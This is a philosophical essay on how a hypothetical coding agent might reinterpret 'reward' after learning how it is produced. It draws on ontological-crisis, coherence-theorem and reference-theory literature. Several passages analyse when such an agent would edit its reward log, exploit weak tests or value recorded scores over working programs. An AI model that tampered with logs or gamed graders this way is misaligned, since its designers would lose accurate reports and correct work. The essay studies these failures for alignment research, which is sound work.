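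To argue from above, however, the coding agent has to know what its reward consisted of. Moving particles are the only candidate for what heat is, but the agent is unsure which of three successive links in a causal chain, if any, was its reward: the verdict, the recorded score or the update signal. Parfit objected that Johnston's way of arguing treats language as more important than reality. Kowalczyk answers that the laws connecting persons with bodies and minds need not be facts about words. The coding agent would need a similar connection between reward and one of the candidates. If it has only a habit of using the word "reward" in a certain way, Parfit's objection looks strong, because that habit would determine what the agent works for. Whether a concept can refer to one thing independently of such habits is a question for theories of reference.

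The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes descriptions of these crises for typically using examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them. Heat is an example of this kind.

### One word for two kinds of heat

Yudkowsky considers a harder version. Suppose the species had lumped together the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace and valued both as "warmth", and its scientists then found that the two are physically different. By default, both kinds keep their value. But the discovery might change how people feel about one of them. They might decide, for instance, that chili was never the sort of warmth they cared about. Yudkowsky says that this rescue is more complicated and that it's less obvious which physical things should inherit the value.

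Rao Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), treats carrying goals between ontologies as a collection of problems that vary in difficulty and need different methods. One broad category concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. Heat seems to belong there, since particles are a finer description of the same thing. The coding agent's problem is closer to the chili case, because its old concept covered several things that its new model separates.

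The coding agent is also worse off than the species. People can eat a chili in a cold room or sit by a fire without eating, so they already know how much they like each kind of warmth by itself. On ordinary tasks, the agent had all four candidates or none. If all four now inherit the value of reward, it still has to decide what some are worth without the others. It could count each as a quarter of a reward, require all four, or accept any one as enough. The table gives the value of each outcome under these goals, again assuming that the other attempts in the group had mixed results.

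| Case | A quarter each | All four required | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, sound tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect program, tests too weak to catch it | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect program, agent alters the log | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct program, a faulty test rejects it | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect program, sound tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can edit the log without anyone noticing. If it counts each candidate as a quarter of the reward, it will try to write a good program and edit the log whenever the tests fail. If it requires all four, it has no reason to edit the log, because that can't make up for a failed test. If any one is enough, it may edit the log without writing the program. All three agents have kept what they valued, so the default doesn't favour any of them. It also doesn't explain why the shares should be equal.

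### Keeping the value or dropping it

Yudkowsky compares three agents to show what can and can't justify a rescue. The first is confused about warmth, knows it, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased every feeling about warmth, so it doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to. The third values moving particles the way the confused agent values warmth.

The agent that erased its feelings and the agent that values particles are both reflectively consistent. So the confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be coherent, if coherence only means approving of one's own goals. A stricter standard, such as refusing any series of trades that is certain to leave one worse off, might settle the choice. The coding agent has more options. It could be consistent whether it dropped reward altogether, kept any one of the four candidates, or kept some combination of them.

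Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the confused agent's intuitions. The agent has no settled principles; if it did, it would only need to calculate. He thinks such an agent, if it is human, will find it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This gives the coding agent a reason to keep valuing reward, if reward is all it wants. But it gives no reason to prefer wanting verdicts over wanting scores, since either would leave the agent with plenty to want.

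Wei Dai takes the option of dropping the value more seriously. In *ontological crisis in humans* (2012), he imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goals refer to the everyday objects in its world model. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function no longer gets the input it needs, and the robot crashes. Dai suggests that humans may not be able to do much better. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it followed some principle. But evolution put our world models together haphazardly, and there may be no principled translation. In that case, he thinks, feelings of nihilism would be legitimate.

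One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. If we require only that the robot still collects change in its original surroundings, a great many translations qualify, and the difficulty arises only if we insist on exactly one. This reply doesn't remove Dai's worry for the coding agent, which has at least four translations that fit everything it did in training. If the agent refuses to pick between them arbitrarily, having four is as bad as having none, and it might give up on reward because there were so many good candidates.

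Giving up on reward need not leave an agent idle. Another of Dai's readers considers someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else, so that other concerns almost never affect a decision. When this person stops believing in God, those other concerns decide everything. Similarly, a coding agent might have slightly preferred short programs but always put reward first. After dropping reward, it could devote itself to writing short programs. Its utility function would not be zero everywhere, so Yudkowsky's intuition wouldn't apply, but hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome.

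Dai also doubts that people translate their values at all. As far as he can tell, we keep our everyday ontology and consult physics only when we need a better prediction. A coding agent could likewise think of tasks as going well or badly, and consider the log only when it had to fix a logging bug. This would work until the agent could change the log for its own benefit. Dai expects the human approach to fail too, in a future where people can have a great many copies of themselves.

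People have some protection against settling these questions badly because they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who becomes convinced that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and may, as Yudkowsky puts it, "snap out of it". An agent that could edit its own weights might lack this protection. Once it had removed every concern except the recorded score, it would have no inclination to reconsider.

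### Whether the argument is circular

Yudkowsky says we *should* rescue our values, but he thinks the notion of "should" needs rescuing too. Many people feel that rightness must be a basic property of the universe that would compel any sufficiently intelligent being who knew about it. If no such property exists, we have to work out what "should" can still mean. An objector can therefore say that Yudkowsky assumes his principle to defend it.

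He replies that the argument begins with an appeal people can feel before they adopt any theory of what "should" means. Someone persuaded by it then works out a clearer notion of "should", and by that standard it was still right not to give up on the notion. He grants that we could call this circular, but says we could equally call it self-consistent.

The initial appeal answers the charge, because someone can be moved by it without already accepting the principle. The later check adds very little. An agent will approve of whichever of the four candidates it settles on, and even an agent that has dropped the value finds nothing to regret, as Yudkowsky accepts. Because every outcome passes, the check can't show that any of them is correct.

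The whole argument then depends on what the confused agent happens to find appealing. Yudkowsky is writing for humans, who share many intuitions, but a coding agent gets its intuitions from training. If it is a language model, human writing may have given it a general reluctance to discard values. It will also have read people who think students should care about learning, others who care about what the teacher thinks, and many who care about the grade.

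### Going back to before a mistake

Heat is real even though it isn't basic, but some things that people have valued aren't real at all. A reader of Dai's post argues that this is a far harder problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and not just to believe that the ghosts are happy. But human values apply to the things in a person's model of the world, and if there are no ghosts, nothing outside the model corresponds to the ghosts in it.

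Yudkowsky's example is caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Suppose you believed in caloric and concluded that it made warm things good. When you learn that caloric doesn't exist, you could stop valuing warmth, or you could find whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that. You could also go back to the feelings you had about warmth before you adopted the theory, and attach them to moving particles. Yudkowsky describes this as retracing your steps after bad reasoning.

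Yudkowsky treats divine command theory, which holds that an act is good because God wants it, in the same way. A believer who concludes that there is no God could despair, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that the theory was supposed to explain. Each response is reflectively consistent once someone has adopted it. He expects a confused person to find returning to those feelings the most appealing.

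That option requires something to go back to. LessWrong treats the loss of faith as a clear human case of ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world without God still contains oneself, other people and ordinary matter. A coding agent that had only ever wanted reward might have very little to go back to.

Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which aliens are born feeling that whatever the Hive Queen commands is right and that she knows everything. Later they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. They have no earlier state to return to. They might decide that commands from a well-informed Queen are good enough, or try to build a Queen who knows as much as possible. He says they would more likely just ask the Hive Queen what to do.

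The coding agent could ask its designers what "reward" meant, and might well do so if it were strongly inclined to please them. They would presumably say they wanted working programs. But their answer would settle the question only for an agent that already thinks their opinion is relevant. An agent leaning towards the recorded score could accept that the designers wanted working programs and still see no reason to want them itself.

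A theory of value can also be free of factual mistakes. Yudkowsky describes Alice, whose parents taught her, truthfully, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. She came to believe in private property, which can change owners only by consent. Later she realises that property consists of atoms, and that her body keeps exchanging atoms with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She could abandon the idea of ownership, or start again from her untutored feelings about what people own and deserve. Or she could keep her theory and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms. Since no obvious factual mistake led her to the theory, Yudkowsky thinks she may well prefer to keep it.

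He doesn't say exactly which theories to keep. One possible rule is to preserve them all unless that would require an enormous stretch. Another is to distrust any theory that came from fragile reasoning, even if it would be easy to carry over. The most drastic is to keep only the feelings people had before any theory. In favour of preserving theories, he suggests that Alice would hardly feel helped if someone trying to work out what she really wanted threw away her most cherished beliefs. Against it, people are very bad at turning feelings into moral theories, and he thinks most of the results are incoherent, evil or both.

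History complicates any rule for undoing what rests on a mistake. Christian belief seems to have played an important part in the rise of opposition to slavery, but someone who thinks those beliefs were false would still not want to undo that opposition. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the results of different rules and reject any that horrified them. But he also raises the objection that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by how little later people cared about a glorious death in battle.

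Suppose the coding agent decided during training that what it wanted was the grader's approval, perhaps because it thought graders never made mistakes. When it learns about weak tests, its theory looks like the caloric theory, and it could go back to its vaguer wish for tasks to go well. Another agent might have known from the start that graders make mistakes and come to value their approval anyway. That agent is more like Alice, and it could keep its theory. Both agents wanted the same thing and now know the same facts, but Yudkowsky's distinction would treat them differently because they wanted it for different reasons. To apply the distinction, each agent would need to know how it came to want approval, and training doesn't leave an agent with a record of its reasons.

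The slavery example has a counterpart here. An agent might have become generally willing to let others check its work because it falsely believed that graders were perfect. Its designers would probably want it to stay willing after it learns that they aren't.

### What is native to a trained agent

People have some feelings before they have any theories, so it is reasonable to tell them to go back to what they felt before the theory. But as Yudkowsky notes of Alice, a theory held for years influences feelings too. Inclinations and beliefs are harder to separate in a trained agent, because training stores both in the weights.

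A language model may also acquire the definition of reward before the desire for it. It reads a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including explanations that define it as a number, and only later becomes inclined to pursue anything of the kind. If "native" means earliest, the definition is native, and an agent that goes back to it has some reason to favour the recorded score. If "native" means whatever argument can't dislodge, the native part may be an inclination to write what the grader will pass, which favours the verdict. The agent could also count as native the crude wish it had early in reinforcement learning, before it understood its own training. But the problem arose because that wish was vague enough to fit all four candidates.

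Humans can apply the idea of "native" to warmth without first settling what the word means, because all these definitions separate the feeling of warmth from the theory of caloric. For the coding agent, different definitions can lead to different goals.

### "As if you'd always known it"

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky also suggests testing a rescue by imagining that you had grown up knowing the truth and that nobody had ever suggested it should distress you. Someone who has warm feelings and has always known that heat is the motion of particles will probably value that motion without thinking it strange. A good rescue should give the same result, with as little added complication as possible.

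The test works for heat because a child who knows about particles still finds the same things warm. But a coding agent that had always known how its reward was produced might have behaved differently in training, and training strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards.

If the log had been editable and unmonitored, an agent that knew about it from the start might have tried changing a 0 to a 1. Training would then have reinforced the edit, and the agent might have come to care about scores. If the designers had inspected the log and penalised tampering, it might have come to care about verdicts instead. If they had also corrected the grader's mistakes, it might have come to care about working programs. All three agents would have known about the log from the start, and each could find its own goal obvious.

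The point in training when the agent gains the knowledge may also matter, because in Højmark and colleagues' experiment the late version of o3 responded to beliefs about its grader far more than the early version did.

The coding agent could try to avoid these complications by imagining its training exactly as it happened, with the same programs, verdicts, scores and updates, except that it knew all along that there were four different things to want. But on ordinary tasks the four would still have occurred together, so what it came to want would depend on which of them it was already disposed to favor, or on which one the documents it read happened to call "reward".

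## What the demand for coherence settles

If the coding agent defaults to keeping what it valued, it could still adopt any of several goals, and reflective consistency rules out none of them. A stricter test is whether an agent's preferences could lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. If they could, it has a reason to change them. Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will avoid such losses, and that their preferences will therefore have a particular form.

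Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out this argument in order to reject it. One strategy dominates another if it turns out better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

1. An agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and choosing the option with the highest average, weighted by probability.
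2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to describe such agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. The other two axioms concern gambles. The theorem does not cover losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The first premise therefore needs a separate argument that an agent that violates one of the axioms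 will lose something, usually the money pump.

### How a money pump works

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred job. After three swaps, the academic is back in the original job and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

An academic who foresaw the whole scheme could stop partway, so Gustafsson also describes a version that works on agents with foresight. Suppose the coding agent prefers a passing verdict to a high recorded score, a high score to a large update signal, and a large update signal to a passing verdict. It has a passing verdict and receives up to three offers. First, it can pay a small fee to keep the verdict and end the dealings. If it declines, it can swap the verdict for a high score. If it declines that too, it can swap the verdict for a large update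 signal.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers the update signal to the verdict. The second offer is therefore a choice between the score and the update signal, and the agent would take the score. That makes the first offer a choice between the score and the verdict minus a small fee. The agent prefers the verdict, so it pays the fee to end up with the verdict, which it could have kept for free.

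An agent with circular preferences among the candidates therefore has to give up one of those preferences, but the money pump doesn't determine which. If the agent drops its preference for the update signal over the verdict, the verdict ranks first. If it drops its preference for the verdict over the score, the score ranks first, and if it drops its preference for the score over the update signal, the update signal does.

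### An agent that can't compare two outcomes

The agent in the crisis is more likely to have no preference between two candidates than to have circular ones. Suppose it is torn between the verdict and the recorded score. It has written a batch of programs, and we can describe each outcome by two counts, the number of programs the grader passes and the number the log records as passes:

- A = (2, 0)
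- A-minus = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 2)

The agent prefers one outcome to another only when the first is at least as good on both counts and better on one. So it prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them.

This differs from indifference. Thornley tests for indifference by slightly improving or worsening one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If the coding agent were indifferent between A and B, removing a pass from A would make it prefer B to A-minus, and it has no such preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

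Suppose the agent has A and somebody offers B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. Then somebody offers A-minus for B, and it may accept that as well. If it makes both trades, it has gone from two passes to one and gained nothing. This can happen even if it knew about both offers beforehand.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this one could have avoided the loss by refusing either trade, without acting against any of its preferences. It has at least two ways to make sure it refuses one.

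### Giving each count a weight

The agent could fill the gap by deciding how much each count matters. Let w be the weight of the verdict:

value = w × (programs passed) + (1 − w) × (passes recorded)

A is then worth 2w, A-minus is worth w, and B is worth 2(1 − w). A beats B only if w is more than one half, and A-minus beats B only if w is more than two thirds.

| Weight on the verdict | Ranking, best first | What the agent does with the two offers |
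|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | B, A, A-minus | Swaps A for B and keeps B |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | A, B, A-minus | Keeps A |
| More than 2/3 | A, A-minus, B | Keeps A |

None of these agents ends up with A-minus. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives an agent complete and transitive preferences, and nobody can money-pump that agent. Coherence gives no reason to choose one weight over another. Other formulas would also be coherent, such as one on which the first pass matters more than the second.

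A weight of exactly 0 or 1 would also be coherent, but the agent would lose a preference it already had. With w equal to 1, it would no longer care whether it got (2, 1) or (2, 0). So an agent that comes to want only the verdict has filled a gap in its preferences but has also stopped wanting something. Yudkowsky's agent that erased its feelings about warmth is also coherent, since no trade can leave it worse off by standards it doesn't have.

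Ordinary training does not constrain the weight w, because when the grader's verdict and the logged score agree, every outcome has the form (n, n), which is worth n whatever w is. An agent could lose by being torn between the two only when they differ.

### Remembering what one gave up

The other repair leaves the gap in place. Thornley suggests that an agent could follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent refuses A-minus because it is worse than the A it gave up, even though the agent still has no preference between A-minus and B.

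Thornley's proof that the rule never makes the agent choose something it likes less than an available alternative requires that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can work out what it will do later. Suppose the agent has given up A and now faces B and C. It likes B less than A, so the rule tells it to take C, even though it likes C less than B. By transitivity it also likes C less than A, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept A and so never faced it.

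The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on past offers. Suppose two copies of the coding agent have the same preferences, and each holds B and is considering a swap for A-minus. The copy that once had A must refuse, but the copy that started with B may accept.

Gustafsson considers this irrational. He argues that giving up A is a sunk cost once A is gone, and that only the options still open should matter. He thinks the mistake is the first trade, which a cautious agent would refuse because it could lead to something worse than A and couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to A.

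But a cautious agent can lose in another way. Suppose a larger batch has left the agent with (3, 0), and it knows that it will receive four offers in this order: (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1). It also knows that accepting any of them ends the dealings.

The cautious agent has no preference between (3, 0) and (0, 1), so it might accept the last offer, (0, 1). That is worse than (0, 2), and refusing (0, 2) can't lead to anything the agent prefers, so it would accept (0, 2) at the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and might choose either. Refusing the first offer, (2, 0), might therefore leave it with (1, 0), which is worse, and can't leave it with anything it prefers. So it accepts (2, 0), although refusing every offer would have kept all three passes.

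This is a version of Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, and unlike the first pair of trades, it forces the loss unless the agent follows Thornley's rule. Under that rule, an agent that had refused (0, 2) would not later accept (0, 1), and one that had refused (2, 0) would not later accept (1, 0). It could foresee ending with either (3, 0) or (0, 2), so it would have no reason to take (2, 0). Whether incomplete preferences must lead to losses therefore depends on whether an agent may take past offers into account.

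An agent could try to justify the rule by counting its history as part of the outcome, so that A-minus after giving up A is worse than A-minus otherwise. Gustafsson replies that a rational agent must be indifferent between the two. Even if he is right, this is a claim about rationality, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction of how agents will behave, a difference Thornley stresses. A trained agent might follow the rule because it works, even if the rule has no rational justification.

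### Whether agents would fill their own gaps

Wentworth originally thought that capable agents could keep gaps in their preferences. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members must all agree to any change. The coding agent would be a committee of two, with one member counting passes from the grader and the other counting passes in the log. The first member vetoes swapping A for B, and the second vetoes swapping B for A. The agent therefore keeps whichever option it started with, and nobody can money-pump it.

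The committee can still miss a gain. Suppose the agent has A, and someone offers to swap A for B and then B for (3, 0). The committee vetoes the first swap and never gets the extra pass. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) grants that a system can be impossible to money-pump and still have no utility function. He adds a second requirement, that the system never turn down free money.

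In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdraw the earlier claim and argue that committee members would do better by making a contract. In the coding agent's case, the member who counts the grader's passes would sometimes allow a swap from A-minus to B, and the other would sometimes allow a swap from B to A. The members can set the two probabilities so that the agent has B as often as before, but A more often and A-minus less often, which helps one member and doesn't hurt the other. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this in their preferences have an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes that the members expect the same offers.

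Thornley replied in the comments that the gain exists only because the committee vetoes trades without looking ahead. An agent that foresaw (3, 0) would swap A for B to get it and wouldn't need a contract, while one that didn't foresee it wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would feel no pressure to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain offers by having the agent treat a swap as a gamble on what might follow.

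Something other than the agent might still complete its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process might do so in advance. Thornley accepts this possibility and doubts only that an agent's own losses would drive it to complete them.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal basis to the case for keeping gaps. His agent compares whole plans and discards any that it likes less than another available plan. It breaks ties among the rest using the plans it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Offered a trade from A to B and then from B to A-minus, it could plan to end with A or B, but never with A-minus.

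Wentworth objected that this agent merely completes its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had always preferred the plan's outcome. Petersen replied that picking an option doesn't show a preference for it. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but it might choose the water next time.

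If the coding agent plans to end with B, it will pursue entries in the log while its programs fail. Its designers will have that problem whether or not the agent would have minded ending with A. But one such plan is poor evidence that the agent took "reward" to mean the recorded score.

Petersen also considers offers that the agent had never imagined. These can force it to choose between options it can't compare, but he proves a limit on how far this can go. The proof assumes that if one outcome is comparable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is comparable with the third. The coding agent's outcomes don't meet this condition, because A and B are each comparable with (2, 2), which is better than both, but not with each other. We therefore can't use the limit to work out how many of the agent's gaps would remain.

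### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers still disagreed in 2025 about how an agent with gaps should choose between gambles. Suppose the coding agent can bet on a fair coin in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Second bet | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The agent has no preference between the two bets' results, whichever way the coin lands, so a principle called Statewise Maximality permits it to choose either bet. But the first bet gives it an even chance of (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the second an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer the first, because that bet offers the same chances of better outcomes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends Stochastic Dominance in cases of this kind.

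The weights support their view here, because the first bet is worth 1 on average and the second 0.5, whatever w is. So an agent that will eventually adopt some weight, but doesn't know which, can already tell that it should take the first bet. Coherence therefore gives the torn agent some guidance that it couldn't get by comparing outcomes directly.

The larger argument was still unsettled in May 2026. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a blog post, cites a rule like Thornley's as a way to avoid exploitation without preferences about everything. It also points out that having a utility function rules out very little, since the function can depend on an agent's actions as well as their results. For example, an agent could maximise utility by copying a profit-seeking trader whenever the trader acts legally and doing nothing otherwise.

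A coding agent could likewise value passing only tests that it hasn't touched, or value passing tests that it wrote itself, and either preference would be coherent. Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that clarifying what goals an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more important than formally modeling how it decides.

### How the order of repairs can matter

If the agent completes its preferences, the result may depend on which gap it fills first. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which complete preferences their contracts would produce, and describe the remaining question as a bargaining problem. In the simplest version of the contract above, the agent comes to prefer A to B and B to A-minus, which corresponds to a weight between one half and two thirds.

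Suppose the agent had instead started with B-minus = (0, 1). The same reasoning would lead it to prefer B to A and A to B-minus, which corresponds to a weight between one third and one half. The two contracts require opposite preferences between A and B, so the agent can't adopt both in full. It may come to favour the verdict if its early opportunities mostly involve getting more passes from the grader, or the score if they mostly involve getting more passes into the log, and it would end up coherent in either case.

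Unlike Gandhi with his pill, the agent would have little reason to resist acquiring a preference either way. Thornley acknowledges that an agent with a gap between two options may not mind coming to prefer one, because it would then choose an option it doesn't currently like any less than the other. A coding agent with such a gap between A and B could therefore accept a pill that made it prefer either one. After taking that pill, it would have a reason to refuse the other.

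## Whether the concept already referred to one thing

The coding agent can put almost any weight on the verdict and the recorded score and still be coherent. But if "reward" referred to one of the four candidates all along, the agent could find out which instead of having to choose, much as chemists found out what water is. Agents with very different habits of thought might then reach the same answer.

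Philosophers disagree about what determines which thing a concept refers to. On a descriptive theory, a concept refers to whatever fits the description its user has in mind. Early in training, the coding agent had only the description "something good that follows when a task goes well", which several things loosely fit. On a causal theory, a concept refers to whatever its user was dealing with when acquiring the concept, even if the user would have described that thing wrongly. So an ignorant agent is more likely to have meant something definite if a causal theory is true.

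### Water and gold

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the best-known causal theory in the 1970s. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody first attaches a name to a thing by perceiving or describing it, which philosophers call a dubbing. Other people pick up the name in conversation, and their use refers to the same thing because a causal chain links it to the dubbing. They can refer to Einstein even if they believe many falsehoods about him. Kripke and Putnam treated words for natural kinds, such as "gold", in a similar way.

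People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. Putnam argues in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that they were referring to any liquid that shares the important physical properties of the liquid in their lakes, which turned out to be H₂O. He imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. In Cohen's (2008) account of the argument, speakers on Earth and Twin Earth could be in the same psychological state, yet one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ.

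Putnam's example of gold is closer to an agent that revises its concepts. Suppose Archimedes called a piece of metal gold, and no test of his day could have shown otherwise, but modern tests show that it is something else. Putnam thinks Archimedes was wrong, because he meant that the metal had the same hidden structure as ordinary gold. In some experiment the metal would have behaved oddly, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks that if we had shown Archimedes this and explained why it happened, he would have agreed that the metal wasn't gold. He would have used new knowledge to correct his use of the word, but by a standard he already accepted.

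If the coding agent's concept works like this, inspecting its own weights may not be enough to tell it what "reward" referred to. Two training runs could produce identical weights even if the training program read scores from a log in the first run and, with no log in the second, took the grader's verdicts directly. The two agents would have the same thoughts about reward, but only the first could have been referring to an entry in a log.

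### The case for the update signal

A causal theory of reference suggests an argument for convergence. The agent acquired its concept of reward by dealing with something that reinforced its behaviour, and the concept referred to that thing even though the agent didn't know what it was. The update signal is what changes the weights, so "reward" meant the update signal. Any agent that trained this way and reasoned carefully would reach the same conclusion.

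Tan's Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, makes a similar argument about humans and animals, drawing on the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. Tan begins with three things that usually happen when something is a reward for somebody: they become more likely to repeat what led to it, they feel pleasure, and their brain produces a learning signal.

Tan argues that the first two are not essential. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", creatures that cannot act but are delighted by sunshine and dismayed by storms. Sunshine seems to be a reward for them even though it can't strengthen any tendency to act. As for pleasure, Tan cites an experiment in which people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a small dose of morphine. They rated doses of that size as worthless and got no pleasure from them, but they wouldn't do the same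 work for salt water.

The learning signal, by contrast, seems to be present in every case and to explain the other effects. In the brain, it takes the form of dopamine released by two small regions. When experimenters played rats a tone and then stimulated these regions, the rats' hearing areas reorganised to process that tone better, but not if the dopamine receptors there were blocked. Tan then applies Kripke and Putnam's principle that the essential property of a kind is the one that best explains its other typical properties, as atomic structure explains the colour and chemistry of gold. Tan concludes that producing a learning signal is what makes something a reward.

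Tan's argument counts against the update signal, however, because on Tan's account a reward is something that tends to *cause* the learning signal. For a hungry rat, the reward is food and the signal is dopamine. In the coding agent's training, the update signal corresponds to dopamine, so the reward would be something that leads to it. A working program, a passing verdict and a high score all do, so the argument leaves all three as candidates.

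A language model also differs from a rat. In Tan's definition, the learning signal arises when the creature represents the reward as having occurred, but the coding agent's training program computes the update whether or not the agent represents anything. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, nothing produces a learning signal in the agent, so the theory, taken strictly, would imply that the finished agent has no desires.

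The appeal to the best explanation is less decisive here than it is for gold. The update signal explains well why the agent's behaviour changed at all, but to explain why training strengthened one program's style rather than another's, we have to mention the tests and what they checked. Putnam himself says that the importance of a property depends on our interests. "Water" may mean the pure chemical in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another.

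### Too many things to refer to

Anyone who gives something a name is in contact with many things at once. A person who points at a tiger is also pointing at an animal and a striped surface, and sees all of these by means of light and an image on the retina. Philosophers call the problem of explaining why the person named the thing *as* a tiger the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as". One solution adds a little description to the causal theory by requiring the person to have at least a rough idea of the kind of thing they are naming. The coding agent's rough idea was that reward *follows* when a task goes well. Taken literally, this rules out intended success, which is the task going well, and leaves the three later links in the chain.

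Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, compares two ways of developing Kripke's theory. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Yang argues that this gives odd results when the information comes from the wrong source. The same problem would arise for a language model, because most of its information about reward comes from human writing about children, dogs and other computer programs. Yang prefers Michael Devitt's account, which allows many separate occasions to ground a name and requires that people refer to the thing under the right general kind.

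Counting how often each candidate was present doesn't help the coding agent much in working out what "reward" referred to. Suppose training rewarded five hundred of its programs, ten of which didn't really work. The verdict and the score were present all five hundred times, and intended success was present 490 times. The update signal has a special claim because it was present on every occasion that could have shaped the concept, since the agent learned nothing from groups in which every attempt passed. But that doesn't show that the concept referred to the update signal, just as light is present whenever anyone takes a photograph, yet most photographs are not *of* light.

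Sometimes a word turns out to cover two things. Putnam's example is "jade", which refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look and feel alike but differ chemically. If both H₂O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, he says, we would now say that there are two kinds of water. He adds that a substance may have so many hidden structures that only its superficial properties matter. By analogy, the coding agent might conclude that there are four kinds of reward and that any of them counts, which would again let it edit the log instead of writing the program.

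Jadeite and nephrite can be found separately, though, as can the heat of chili and the heat of a fireplace. The coding agent's case is more like one in which the two minerals had only ever occurred in the same rocks. Someone who named such a rock "jade" might have meant either mineral, or only the combination.

Hartry Field described a case more like this in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, and relativity has two candidates for it. Proper mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass grows with speed v:

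relativistic mass = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Newton believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. He also believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on how fast the observer is moving, which is true of proper mass. Neither quantity fits both beliefs. Even at 300 kilometres per second they differ by only about one part in two million, so nothing Newton measured could have tied his word to one of them. Field concluded that there was no fact about which he meant. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "mass" partially referred to both.

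On Field's view, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In the seven cases in the first table above, "The agent got its reward" is true when a correct program passes sound tests in a mixed group, false when an incorrect one fails them, and neither in the other five. Agents that accepted Field's view would all agree about this, so their reflection would converge on the conclusion that the old concept gives no answer in exactly the cases where the agent needs one.

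Other philosophers think such cases are unusual. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to settle exactly which assumptions define a scientific term, but argues that this vagueness normally leaves the reference definite. That is plausible when every reasonable way of sharpening the definition picks out the same thing, but different ways of sharpening "reward" pick out different things. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging a term from physics by whether we can specify its supposed referent within the range of conditions where the old theory was accurate. For the coding agent, that range is ordinary training. All four candidates exist there and we can specify each one, so the test supports the claim that "reward" referred to something real but doesn't single out one of them.

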